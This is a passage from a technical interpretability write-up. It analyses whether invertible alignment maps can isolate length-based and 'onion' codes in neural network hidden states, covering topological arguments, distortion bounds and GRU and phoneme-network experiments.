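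This doesn't show that Pythia stores grammatical number in length, because a network can depend on its states having a normal length without storing any variable there. The test also used only 200 sentence pairs, and models with a different kind of normalisation showed a different pattern.

### What layer normalisation does to length

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates of a hidden state h and divides by their standard deviation. Ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it gives the same result for h and 2h. If the later layers receive the hidden state only after normalisation, swapping its length for another never changes the output.

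However, most transformer layers add their output to the unnormalised state, so length still determines how much that addition turns the state. An addition of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 20 turns it by 14 degrees, but the same addition turns a state of length 10 by 27 degrees. This may explain part of the damage that Vardhan and Teja observed. Restoring the original outputs of the normalisation layers recovered 29.9% of the loss caused by changing length.

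Normalisation also preserves the length of one part of a state relative to the rest, so a magnitude code that uses only some of a layer's coordinates can survive it.

### The sphere argument

Now suppose the length of the whole hidden state encodes V, with states of length 1 and 2 in every direction. We show that no homeomorphism of the full space can isolate V in a block smaller than the whole space. The proof is ours, although closely related proofs exist.

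1. Take a state a of length 1, and consider all latent vectors with the same value of V's block as φ(a). The other coordinates are free, so these vectors form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, which is connected and extends to infinity.
2. φ⁻¹ maps this set to a set S of hidden states that contains a. Because φ⁻¹ is continuous, S is connected.
3. S is also unbounded. If it were bounded, φ would map it to a bounded set, because a continuous map on the full space sends bounded sets to bounded sets. But the flat set is unbounded.
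4. S therefore contains a point inside the sphere of radius 2 and a point outside it. A connected set can't get from one to the other without crossing the sphere, so S contains some state b of length 2.

The states a and b have the same value in V's block, so swapping V from b into a leaves a unchanged, although it should double the length. Every normalizing flow defined on the full space is a homeomorphism, so the argument applies to such flows of any depth.

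Olah (2014) makes a related claim in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, that a network can separate a disc from the ring around it only if some layer has at least three hidden units. Narrower layers either keep the disc surrounded or collapse it onto the ring. The closest proof to ours is in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018). It shows that in one-to-one networks whose layers are as wide as the input, the set of inputs that give a particular output value is either empty or unbounded. Our argument is essentially the same for a block of one coordinate, and it extends to larger blocks because steps 1 to 4 work as long as at least one coordinate is outside the block.

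*Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) proves the corresponding result for neural ODEs, which can't move an inner ball and a surrounding shell to opposite sides of a flat boundary. That result concerns a linear classifier applied to the latents, whereas the sphere argument rules out any way of reading the length from the block, because a and b give exactly the same block value.

### How many swaps does this spoil?

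The proof guarantees only one bad source for each short base, and an experiment with finitely many states may never include it. A diffeomorphism can rearrange any finite list of points, so it can isolate length perfectly on the observed states by distorting the space between them.

Experiments show this squeezing. Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on 1,000 points in a disc and 2,000 in a ring around it. It eventually fitted the data approximately, but the flow pushed the disc out through gaps in the ring and came to require much more computation. The error was large on slices of the data held out of training. Johnson trained a network with six layers of two neurons on a similar task. Its decision boundary left a narrow neck from the centre to the outside instead of forming a closed loop. Olah says the easy route is to stretch the tangled parts as thin as possible, and expects this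 to produce very high derivatives.

A distortion bound widens the neck. Suppose the threshold between short and long is 1.5, so that every state has a margin of 0.5. If a source lies within ε of b, swapping its V into a moves a by at most K·ε, so the swap fails if K·ε is less than 0.5. With K = 10, swaps from all sources within 0.05 of b fail. These sources make up about 0.8% of the long states if the directions of the long states are spread evenly over the plane.

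This share falls quickly as the dimension grows. In eight dimensions, the same calculation guarantees failure for less than one long source in a trillion. Real maps may fail much more often than this minimum, but in a wide layer the sphere argument alone does not imply a low IIA.

### When the states leave a gap

The proof requires long states in every direction. If all the states avoid some ray from the origin, we can use polar coordinates. In the plane these are the length r and the angle θ, measured so that the jump from 180 to −180 degrees lies on the missing ray. Swapping r gives the new state the source's length and leaves the angle unchanged, so the new state also avoids the ray. The coordinates are smooth away from the ray and the origin. By a standard result in differential topology, we can extend them from the region the states occupy to a diffeomorphism of the whole plane.

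The map becomes steeper as the gap around the ray gets narrower, because states on opposite sides are close together but have very different angles. By our calculation, if the empty sector has an angle of 2δ, the smallest possible K on the occupied region is

(r_max/r_min)·(π − δ)/sin δ

where r_max and r_min are the longest and shortest lengths. The table gives the values for lengths between 1 and 2.

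| Angle of the empty sector | K |
|---|---|
| 180 degrees | 3.1 |
| 90 degrees | 6.7 |
| 10 degrees | 70 |
| 2 degrees | 358 |

In wide layers the gap is usually large. Suppose a million hidden states point in random directions in a layer of 1,024 neurons, the width of Pythia-410M. Two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a ray drawn at random will typically be about 81 degrees or more from all the states. Stereographic projection, which flattens a sphere with one point removed, then gives coordinates for the directions. By our calculation, K is at most about 2.4 times r_max/r_min. New states will usually point away from the ray too. The hidden states of real language models tend to cluster in a limited range of directions, which should make the gap even easier to find.

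The sphere argument is therefore a serious obstacle mainly in narrow layers, where a moderate number of states can surround the origin closely.

### When the layer has another coordinate

In d dimensions, the directions form a sphere, and a sphere can't fit into the d − 1 coordinates left after setting one aside for length. With one extra coordinate, it fits. When Dupont and colleagues padded their data with zeros, as Zhang and colleagues did for reflections, the flow lifted the inner disc out of the ring and had almost no error on the missing slices. An alignment map can't add coordinates to a hidden state, but it can use a spare direction if the layer has one.

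Our construction for this case is a special form of the earlier read-then-write method. Let the state be (x, s), where s is the spare coordinate and is 0 on every observed state. An additive coupling layer writes the length into it, and an affine coupling layer then divides x by the result:

t = s + |x|
y = x/t

On observed states, t is the length r and y is the direction u. If t is V's block, a swap combines t = r_source with y = u_base. To decode this, we first multiply and then subtract:

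x′ = t·y = r_source·u_base
s′ = t − |x′| = r_source − r_source = 0

The swapped state has the source's length and the base's direction. The spare coordinate returns to 0, whereas the general construction leaves a value there. For example, the base (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the source has length 10, the swapped state is (6, 8).

The division needs care because t can be zero or negative in parts of the space that contain no observed states. We can divide instead by a smooth function of t that is always positive and equals t whenever t is at least r_min. We can also replace |x| near zero with a smooth function. The map is then a diffeomorphism of the full space, and every swap between observed states stays the same.

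This does not contradict the sphere argument. The states that share a value of t still form a connected, unbounded set, but they reach greater lengths only where s is negative, and no observed state lies there.

The construction also works approximately when the direction isn't completely spare. If s varies a little, a swap multiplies the whole state by t_source/t_base. When s is at most 1% of the length, this factor is within about 2% of the correct one.

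Even a coordinate that the network uses can provide the room, as long as its values are bounded. Let b be such a coordinate, and choose a constant C that makes b + C positive. Three affine coupling steps are enough:

t = (b + C)·|x|
y = x/t
r = t·|y|

After these steps, y equals u/(b + C), which encodes both the direction u and the value of b, while the other coordinate holds only the length r. If we replace the base's r with the source's and undo the steps, we get x′ = r_source·u_base, and b keeps its base value. A flow can therefore isolate a magnitude code without any spare direction if the code uses only some of a layer's coordinates.

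The RevNets of Sutter and colleagues use only additive steps, so they can't divide a vector by its length directly. One reversible layer can still isolate the length r of a d-dimensional vector x if the other half of the layer's input has d + 1 spare coordinates. The layer's first function, F, writes r and the unit vector u = x/r into those coordinates, and its second function, G, subtracts r·u from x, leaving zero. If we then replace the base input's r with the source input's, decoding sets x to r_source·u_base and clears the spare coordinates.

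### Distortion, and what happens near zero

The distortion of the coordinates (length, direction) follows from an identity for any two vectors with lengths r and r′ and directions u and u′:

|r·u − r′·u′|² = (r − r′)² + r·r′·|u − u′|²

If we multiply the direction by r_max, the squared distance between the latents is (r − r′)² + r_max²·|u − u′|². The distance between two latents is then at least the distance between their states and at most r_max/r_min times that distance, so K is at most r_max/r_min on the observed states.

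No relabelling within the blocks can improve on this if two directions occur at both the shortest and the longest length. The direction block gives each direction the same value at every length, so the two directions are equally far apart in that block at both lengths, although the states themselves are r_max/r_min times further apart at the longer one. Using a bounded coordinate b instead of a spare one raises K to at most (r_max + B)/r_min, where B is the range of b. For lengths between 1 and 2 and a range of 1, this bound is 3, compared with 2 for a spare coordinate.

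These values are small compared with many in the earlier examples of trivial alignments. In the layers of Pythia-410M that Vardhan and Teja changed, typical vector lengths range from 15 to 25, a ratio of about 1.7. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) reports that lengths are tightly concentrated in the last eight layers of three language models, so the ratio there should be close to 1. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths vary much more in Gemma than in Llama and Qwen models. If attention outputs shrink as 1/√t, isolating position would need a K of about 32 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

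The ratio grows without limit as the shortest length approaches zero. For example, states of length 0.01 and 2 require a K of 200. A large ratio also makes swaps unreliable, because lengthening a state enlarges its errors by the same factor. If noise has moved the shorter state by 0.005, a swap that raises its length to 2 increases that error to 1.

If a network represents V = 0 by setting x to the zero vector, x loses its direction. Swapping in V = 1 would have to restore that direction, which no alignment map can do unless another part of the layer contains a copy of it.

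## Can a restricted map separate the items of an onion code?

A map with modest distortion can separate the items of an onion code if each item's scale is clearly less than half that of the item before it and the layer has spare directions. Linear maps can't do this, but non-linear maps with a single hidden layer can if the layer's width doubles with every extra item. The small recurrent networks from the previous section seem to use such a code, although newer experiments suggest that trained networks can depart from its pure form.

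### Networks that repeat a sequence

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which store all their memory in a single hidden state, to repeat sequences. Each sequence had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols. After a special token marked the end, the network began repeating the sequence, receiving each token it produced as its next input. The hidden state at the end of the input therefore had to hold the whole sequence. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 neurons, and even the smallest repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake.

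Each neuron in a GRU has a gate that controls how much new input the neuron takes in. In a network with 1,024 neurons, different gates closed sharply at different positions, so each token was stored in its own neurons. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each later token entered at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the small networks lack room for any other code. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and 64 neurons are too few to give each combination its own direction. An onion code needs only 30 directions and nine scales.

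The network reads this code by peeling off one token at a time. The first token has the largest scale, so it dominates the hidden state and the output layer picks it. At the next step, the network receives that token as input and subtracts its contribution. The second token now dominates, and the process repeats.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues tried three interventions on the final hidden state. The first was a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to one position. The second did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion intervention, replaces the token at position j by adding a vector:

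h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token])

Here E is a learned vector for each symbol, and s_j is a learned scale for each neuron, made of an exponential decay in j, a linear term and a constant. The table gives the accuracy of each intervention.

| Neurons | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs of tokens | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
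| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-neuron networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks can't peel, and the linear search for pairs reached 95% in them, so size alone doesn't explain why the search fails in the other small networks.

Attempts to read the sequence directly from the 64-neuron networks gave similar results. A linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a small non-linear network 4%. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered 25% without feedback and 98% with it. A probe that Csordás and colleagues designed to peel off one token at a time recovered 97%. The decoder therefore needs both to take several steps and to choose a definite token at each one, so that it can subtract exactly the right amount.

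### What the onion intervention tests

A successful onion intervention does not prove that a network uses an onion code, because the intervention also worked on the largest networks, where each position has a linear subspace. It reached 98% on 1,024-neuron networks trained without feedback, where the linear search was perfect. Csordás and colleagues think that the intervention can imitate sharply closing gates by giving each neuron a different rate of decay. The evidence for an onion code in the smallest networks therefore depends on the linear interventions failing where the onion intervention succeeds.

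Unlike the trivial alignments, the intervention adds a vector that depends only on the position, the old token and the new token. In the earlier four-input example, no fixed vector of this kind could make the wrong algorithm work, because the map had to do a comparison that the network didn't do. Here the same vector works for most sequences, so the network itself must be combining the new token with the others.

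However, the researcher specifies which token the intervention removes, whereas an alignment map has to identify that token from the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues describe a map that does this. It uses the peeling probe to identify the tokens, lists their vectors, and appends what remains of the hidden state after subtracting them. For nine tokens and 64 neurons, this list has 640 numbers. An alignment map must have as many latent coordinates as the layer has neurons, so this map does not qualify. The probe's mistakes also make its inverse only approximate.

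### An onion code for eight bits

A toy code lets us check whether a true alignment map exists and how much it has to stretch. The code and the calculations about it are our own. One neuron stores eight bits as

x = b₁g + b₂g² + … + b₈g⁸

where g is the ratio between successive scales. With g = 1/4, the bits are simply the digits of x in base 4. The layer also has eight spare directions, s₁ to s₈, which are 0 on every observed state, and the later layers read only x.

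No linear map isolates any of the bits. A linear swap adds a fixed vector multiplied by x_source − x_base. If the source and base agree on the swapped bit but differ on another, the swap must leave x unchanged, so the fixed vector can't have a component along x. The swap then never changes x, which is what the later layers read, even when the source and base differ on the swapped bit.

Two additive coupling layers are enough. The first copies each bit's contribution into its own spare direction, and the second subtracts all the contributions from x:

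t_j = s_j + r_j(x), for j = 1 to 8
y = x − (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₈)

The function r_j reads the contribution of bit j. It equals b_j·gʲ at each of the 256 values that x can take, and follows a straight line between neighbouring values. On observed states, t_j is therefore b_j·gʲ and y is 0. Each t_j is the block of one bit. To decode, we add the contributions back and then clear the spare directions:

x = y + t₁ + t₂ + … + t₈
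s_j = t_j − r_j(x)

For example, let g = 1/4, with base 01100000 and source 10000000. The base has x = 1/16 + 1/64 = 5/64, and the source has x = 16/64. Swapping the first bit changes t₁ from 0 to 16/64, so decoding gives x = 21/64, which is the code for 11100000. The contribution that each r_j reads from x now matches the one in t_j, so the spare directions return to 0. The same happens for every swap, whether of one bit or several, because any combination of contributions adds up to a valid code.

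A single reversible layer of a RevNet can carry out both steps if x and the spare directions lie in different halves of the vector. We need only one spare direction to isolate one bit at a time and leave the other seven together in y.

### How much does the map stretch?

Two codes can differ in several bits. In the latent space, the differences lie at right angles to each other, so they can't cancel. In x they lie along one line, where they can cancel or reinforce each other. They cancel most between 01111111 and 10000000, and reinforce each other most between 00000000 and 11111111. Both pairs differ in all eight bits, so their latent distances are equal, and the map's distortion on the observed states is the ratio of their distances in x:

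K = (1 + S)/(1 − S), where S = g + g² + … + g⁷

As the number of bits grows, this approaches 1/(1 − 2g) for any g below 1/2. With g = 1/4 it approaches 2, so adding more bits eventually barely changes it.

The table compares this K with the minimum from the stronger distortion inequality, for alignments whose swaps all give exactly the right x. The last column shows the result when every block must contain 0 or 1 instead of a scaled contribution.

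| Ratio g | K that any exact alignment needs | K of this map on the observed states | K if every block must contain 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 16,384 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 610 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 255 | 384 |

With g = 1/2, the bits are ordinary binary digits, and the codes 01111111 and 10000000 are only 1/256 apart. Replacing the first bit of 01111111 with the first bit of 10000000 must give 11111111, which is 1/2 away from 01111111. Even the simpler inequality therefore requires a K of at least 128. Each further bit roughly doubles this minimum, whatever the map.

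The last column requires latents that differ in a single bit to be one unit apart. This choice of units is arbitrary, because rescaling a block doesn't change any intervention, but it can make K very large. With g = 1/4, states that differ only in the last bit are 1/65,536 apart, so the map must stretch that gap by a factor of 65,536. States that differ only in the first bit are 1/4 apart and need a stretch of only 4, which makes K 65,536/4 = 16,384. The requirement therefore makes the codes with the most widely separated scales look the hardest to align, although they are the easiest.

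The map also has to be well behaved at points other than the observed states. With g = 1/4 and eight bits, its K on the whole space is about 17. We may want r_j to stay constant near each code, so that small errors in x don't affect the reading. If the constant parts take up half of each gap between codes, K rises to about 36. We can round the corners to make the map smooth while increasing K by as little as we like. K grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits on the whole space, but not on the observed states.

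### Width or depth

K does not measure how large a network must be to compute r₈. As x runs through the 256 codes in order, the last bit changes 255 times. With a single input, a network with one hidden layer of w ReLU units computes a function with at most w + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold between 0 and 1 only once, so reading the last bit takes at least 254 units. For n bits, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 2 units, which is over a billion for 30 bits.

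If the map peels the bits off one at a time, it needs far fewer units. Layer j of this second map handles only bit j:

t_j = s_j + ramp_j(x), and then x is replaced by x − t_j

The earlier layers have already removed bits 1 to j − 1. What remains of x is at least gʲ if b_j is 1, and at most the sum of all the later contributions if b_j is 0. With g below 1/2, there is a gap between these two values. The ramp is 0 below the gap, gʲ above it, and a straight line in between. Two ReLU units can compute it, and two more can pass t_j on for the subtraction. Eight reversible layers with a hidden size of 2 therefore separate all eight bits.

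Sutter and colleagues used ten-layer RevNets with a hidden size of 16 on their 16-neuron networks. These RevNets are large enough for this if x lies in one half of the vector and the eight spare directions lie in the other. Their one-layer RevNets are too small, because the largest hidden size they report for any map is 64.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves a general version of this trade-off. For every k, some function can be computed with about k³ layers of constant width, but a network with at most k layers needs at least about 2ᵏ units to approximate it. The proof counts how often a network's output can cross a threshold along a straight line. Adding a layer can multiply the number of crossings, whereas widening a layer only adds to it. A ReLU network with m units in l layers can have at most 2(2m/l)ˡ crossings. A three-layer network therefore needs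 at least 1,200 units to read the last of 30 bits, whereas peeling takes about 90 units spread over 30 layers.

Telgarsky's functions are very steep, so a Lipschitz limit might seem to exclude the map for the onion code too. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), which presents a simpler version of the result, notes that its sawtooth function with k repetitions has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2ᵏ. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the advantage of depth for such sawtooths disappears if we measure a network's complexity by a norm instead of by its number of neurons.

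The function that reads the last bit of an onion code also has many teeth, but with g = 1/4 each is only 1/65,536 high, and no slope in any r_j exceeds 1.5. The function becomes steep only if we require its output to be 0 or 1. Limits on width and limits on steepness therefore exclude different maps, and only the limits on width prevent a map from reading the onion code.

How we enforce a limit on K also matters. For the eight-layer peeling map with g = 1/4, bounding every entry of the Jacobian and of its inverse shows that K is at most 98 on the whole space. Multiplying the distortions of the separate coupling steps, as we would to guarantee a limit layer by layer, gives a bound of about 80 million. A limit of 100 would therefore allow the map if we measured its distortion directly, but a network that had to guarantee the limit layer by layer could not represent this version of it.

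Smoothness, invertibility and volume preservation all allow a map to separate the code, since both maps consist of additive coupling layers and we can round their corners. At g = 1/4, a map can also separate it under a limit of K = 20, but has to be wide instead of deep. At g = 1/2, no map can separate it even under a limit of K = 100. These results only concern which maps exist. We know of no experiment that trained a RevNet to separate an onion code, and finding the map by gradient descent could be difficult because the last items contribute so little to the hidden state.

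### How closely do trained networks follow the toy code?

The code for token sequences includes the bit code as a special case. If a sequence uses only two of the symbols and every neuron decays at the same rate, the hidden states lie on one line, parallel to the difference between the two symbols' vectors, with the same spacing as the codes for bits.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy network in this way. It fixes the ratio between scales at 0.4 and learns only the symbols' vectors and the output layer. All five copies they trained repeated sequences perfectly. They chose a ratio below 0.5 so that the later tokens together could never outweigh the current one. The distortion K also becomes unmanageable at exactly 0.5. For nine bits with a ratio of 0.4, K on the observed states is 5.

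In the trained GRUs, however, each neuron can have its own decay rate, which could leave too few spare directions. If all the rates were equal, the states would vary only within the span of the 30 symbol vectors, leaving at least 18 spare directions in a 48-neuron network. With different rates, the states could vary in all 48 directions.

The last items are particularly sensitive to this. If s_j varies slightly between inputs, swapping t_j also transfers that variation from the source into x. This error must stay well below the item's scale, which is 1/65,536 for the last bit when g = 1/4. A different map could write the bit at a larger scale, above the variation in s_j, but it would have to stretch the bit much more. It is not known whether a map with low distortion exists when there is no spare direction.

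The trained networks must also spread the code over many neurons. Our toy code with g = 1/4 needs 15 significant binary digits in its one neuron, but Csordás and colleagues found that the networks learned onion codes easily in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight. They suggest that the networks store redundant copies in different neurons and combine them.

Nobody seems to have measured the distortion that these networks require. It would be easy to estimate, because the onion intervention already gives h′ for each swap. Comparing the distances from h′ to the base and the source with the distance between the base and the source would give a lower bound on K.

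### Codes that turn as they shrink

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that departs further from the toy. This recurrent network has 128 hidden units and repeats English words, given as sequences of phonemes. Each phoneme changed the network's state, and the change was smaller at later positions, as in an onion code, while in untrained networks it stayed the same size. But the direction of the change also turned, so that the same phoneme produced similar changes at neighbouring positions and almost perpendicular changes at distant ones.

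They call this a spiral code, and they tested it by editing one phoneme in the network's state. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Intervention | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, single positions | 0% | 10% |
| Linear, pairs of positions | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

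The spiral intervention has fewer parameters than the onion one, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its advantage. Adding rotation raised accuracy from 64% to 72% with a scale that only decays, but lowered it from 65% to 62% with the onion scale, which also has a linear term. When both words were real, the onion and spiral interventions each succeeded more than 99% of the time, so their accuracy differs only on unfamiliar sequences.

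The rotation still allows an alignment map, because our construction requires the state to be a sum of one contribution per item but doesn't require the contributions to share a direction. Rotation also reduces the distortion, because contributions in different directions cancel less. If they were all at right angles to each other, K would be 1 and an orthogonal map would be enough. A spiral code therefore lies between an onion code and a linear one.

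A similar pattern appears in much simpler networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Sharma and co-authors on linear recurrent networks, many with only two neurons, trained to recall earlier inputs after a delay. The trained networks stored items along directions that spiral as the items age. Spirals arise naturally here because the network applies the same matrix to the stored items at every step, and a matrix that rotates and shrinks them moves them along a spiral. The oldest items would then be the smallest, whereas in the GRUs the first token is the largest.

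The failed edits in the phoneme network are harder to reconcile with the toy code. The unedited network could repeat every target word, so a suitable state always existed, but spiral edits towards invented words reached one only 72% of the time. The most flexible edit that Momeni and colleagues tried, which fitted each position's scale separately, did only slightly better, at 77%. The spiral's accuracy rose to 87% when they excluded words containing three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in training.

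A phoneme's contribution therefore seems to depend partly on its neighbours. An alignment map could account for this by letting the displacement depend on the rest of the base. But the trivial alignments relied on that freedom too, so a high IIA from such a map would be weaker evidence than success with a fixed displacement.

Momeni and colleagues studied one network of one size, and they expect the code to change with size, as it did in the GRUs. Csordás and colleagues note that onion codes suit tasks that read items back in order, since the network must remove the larger items before it can reach a later one. They suspect that large language models are also under pressure to compress many features into limited space, but they did not test whether these models use onion codes.
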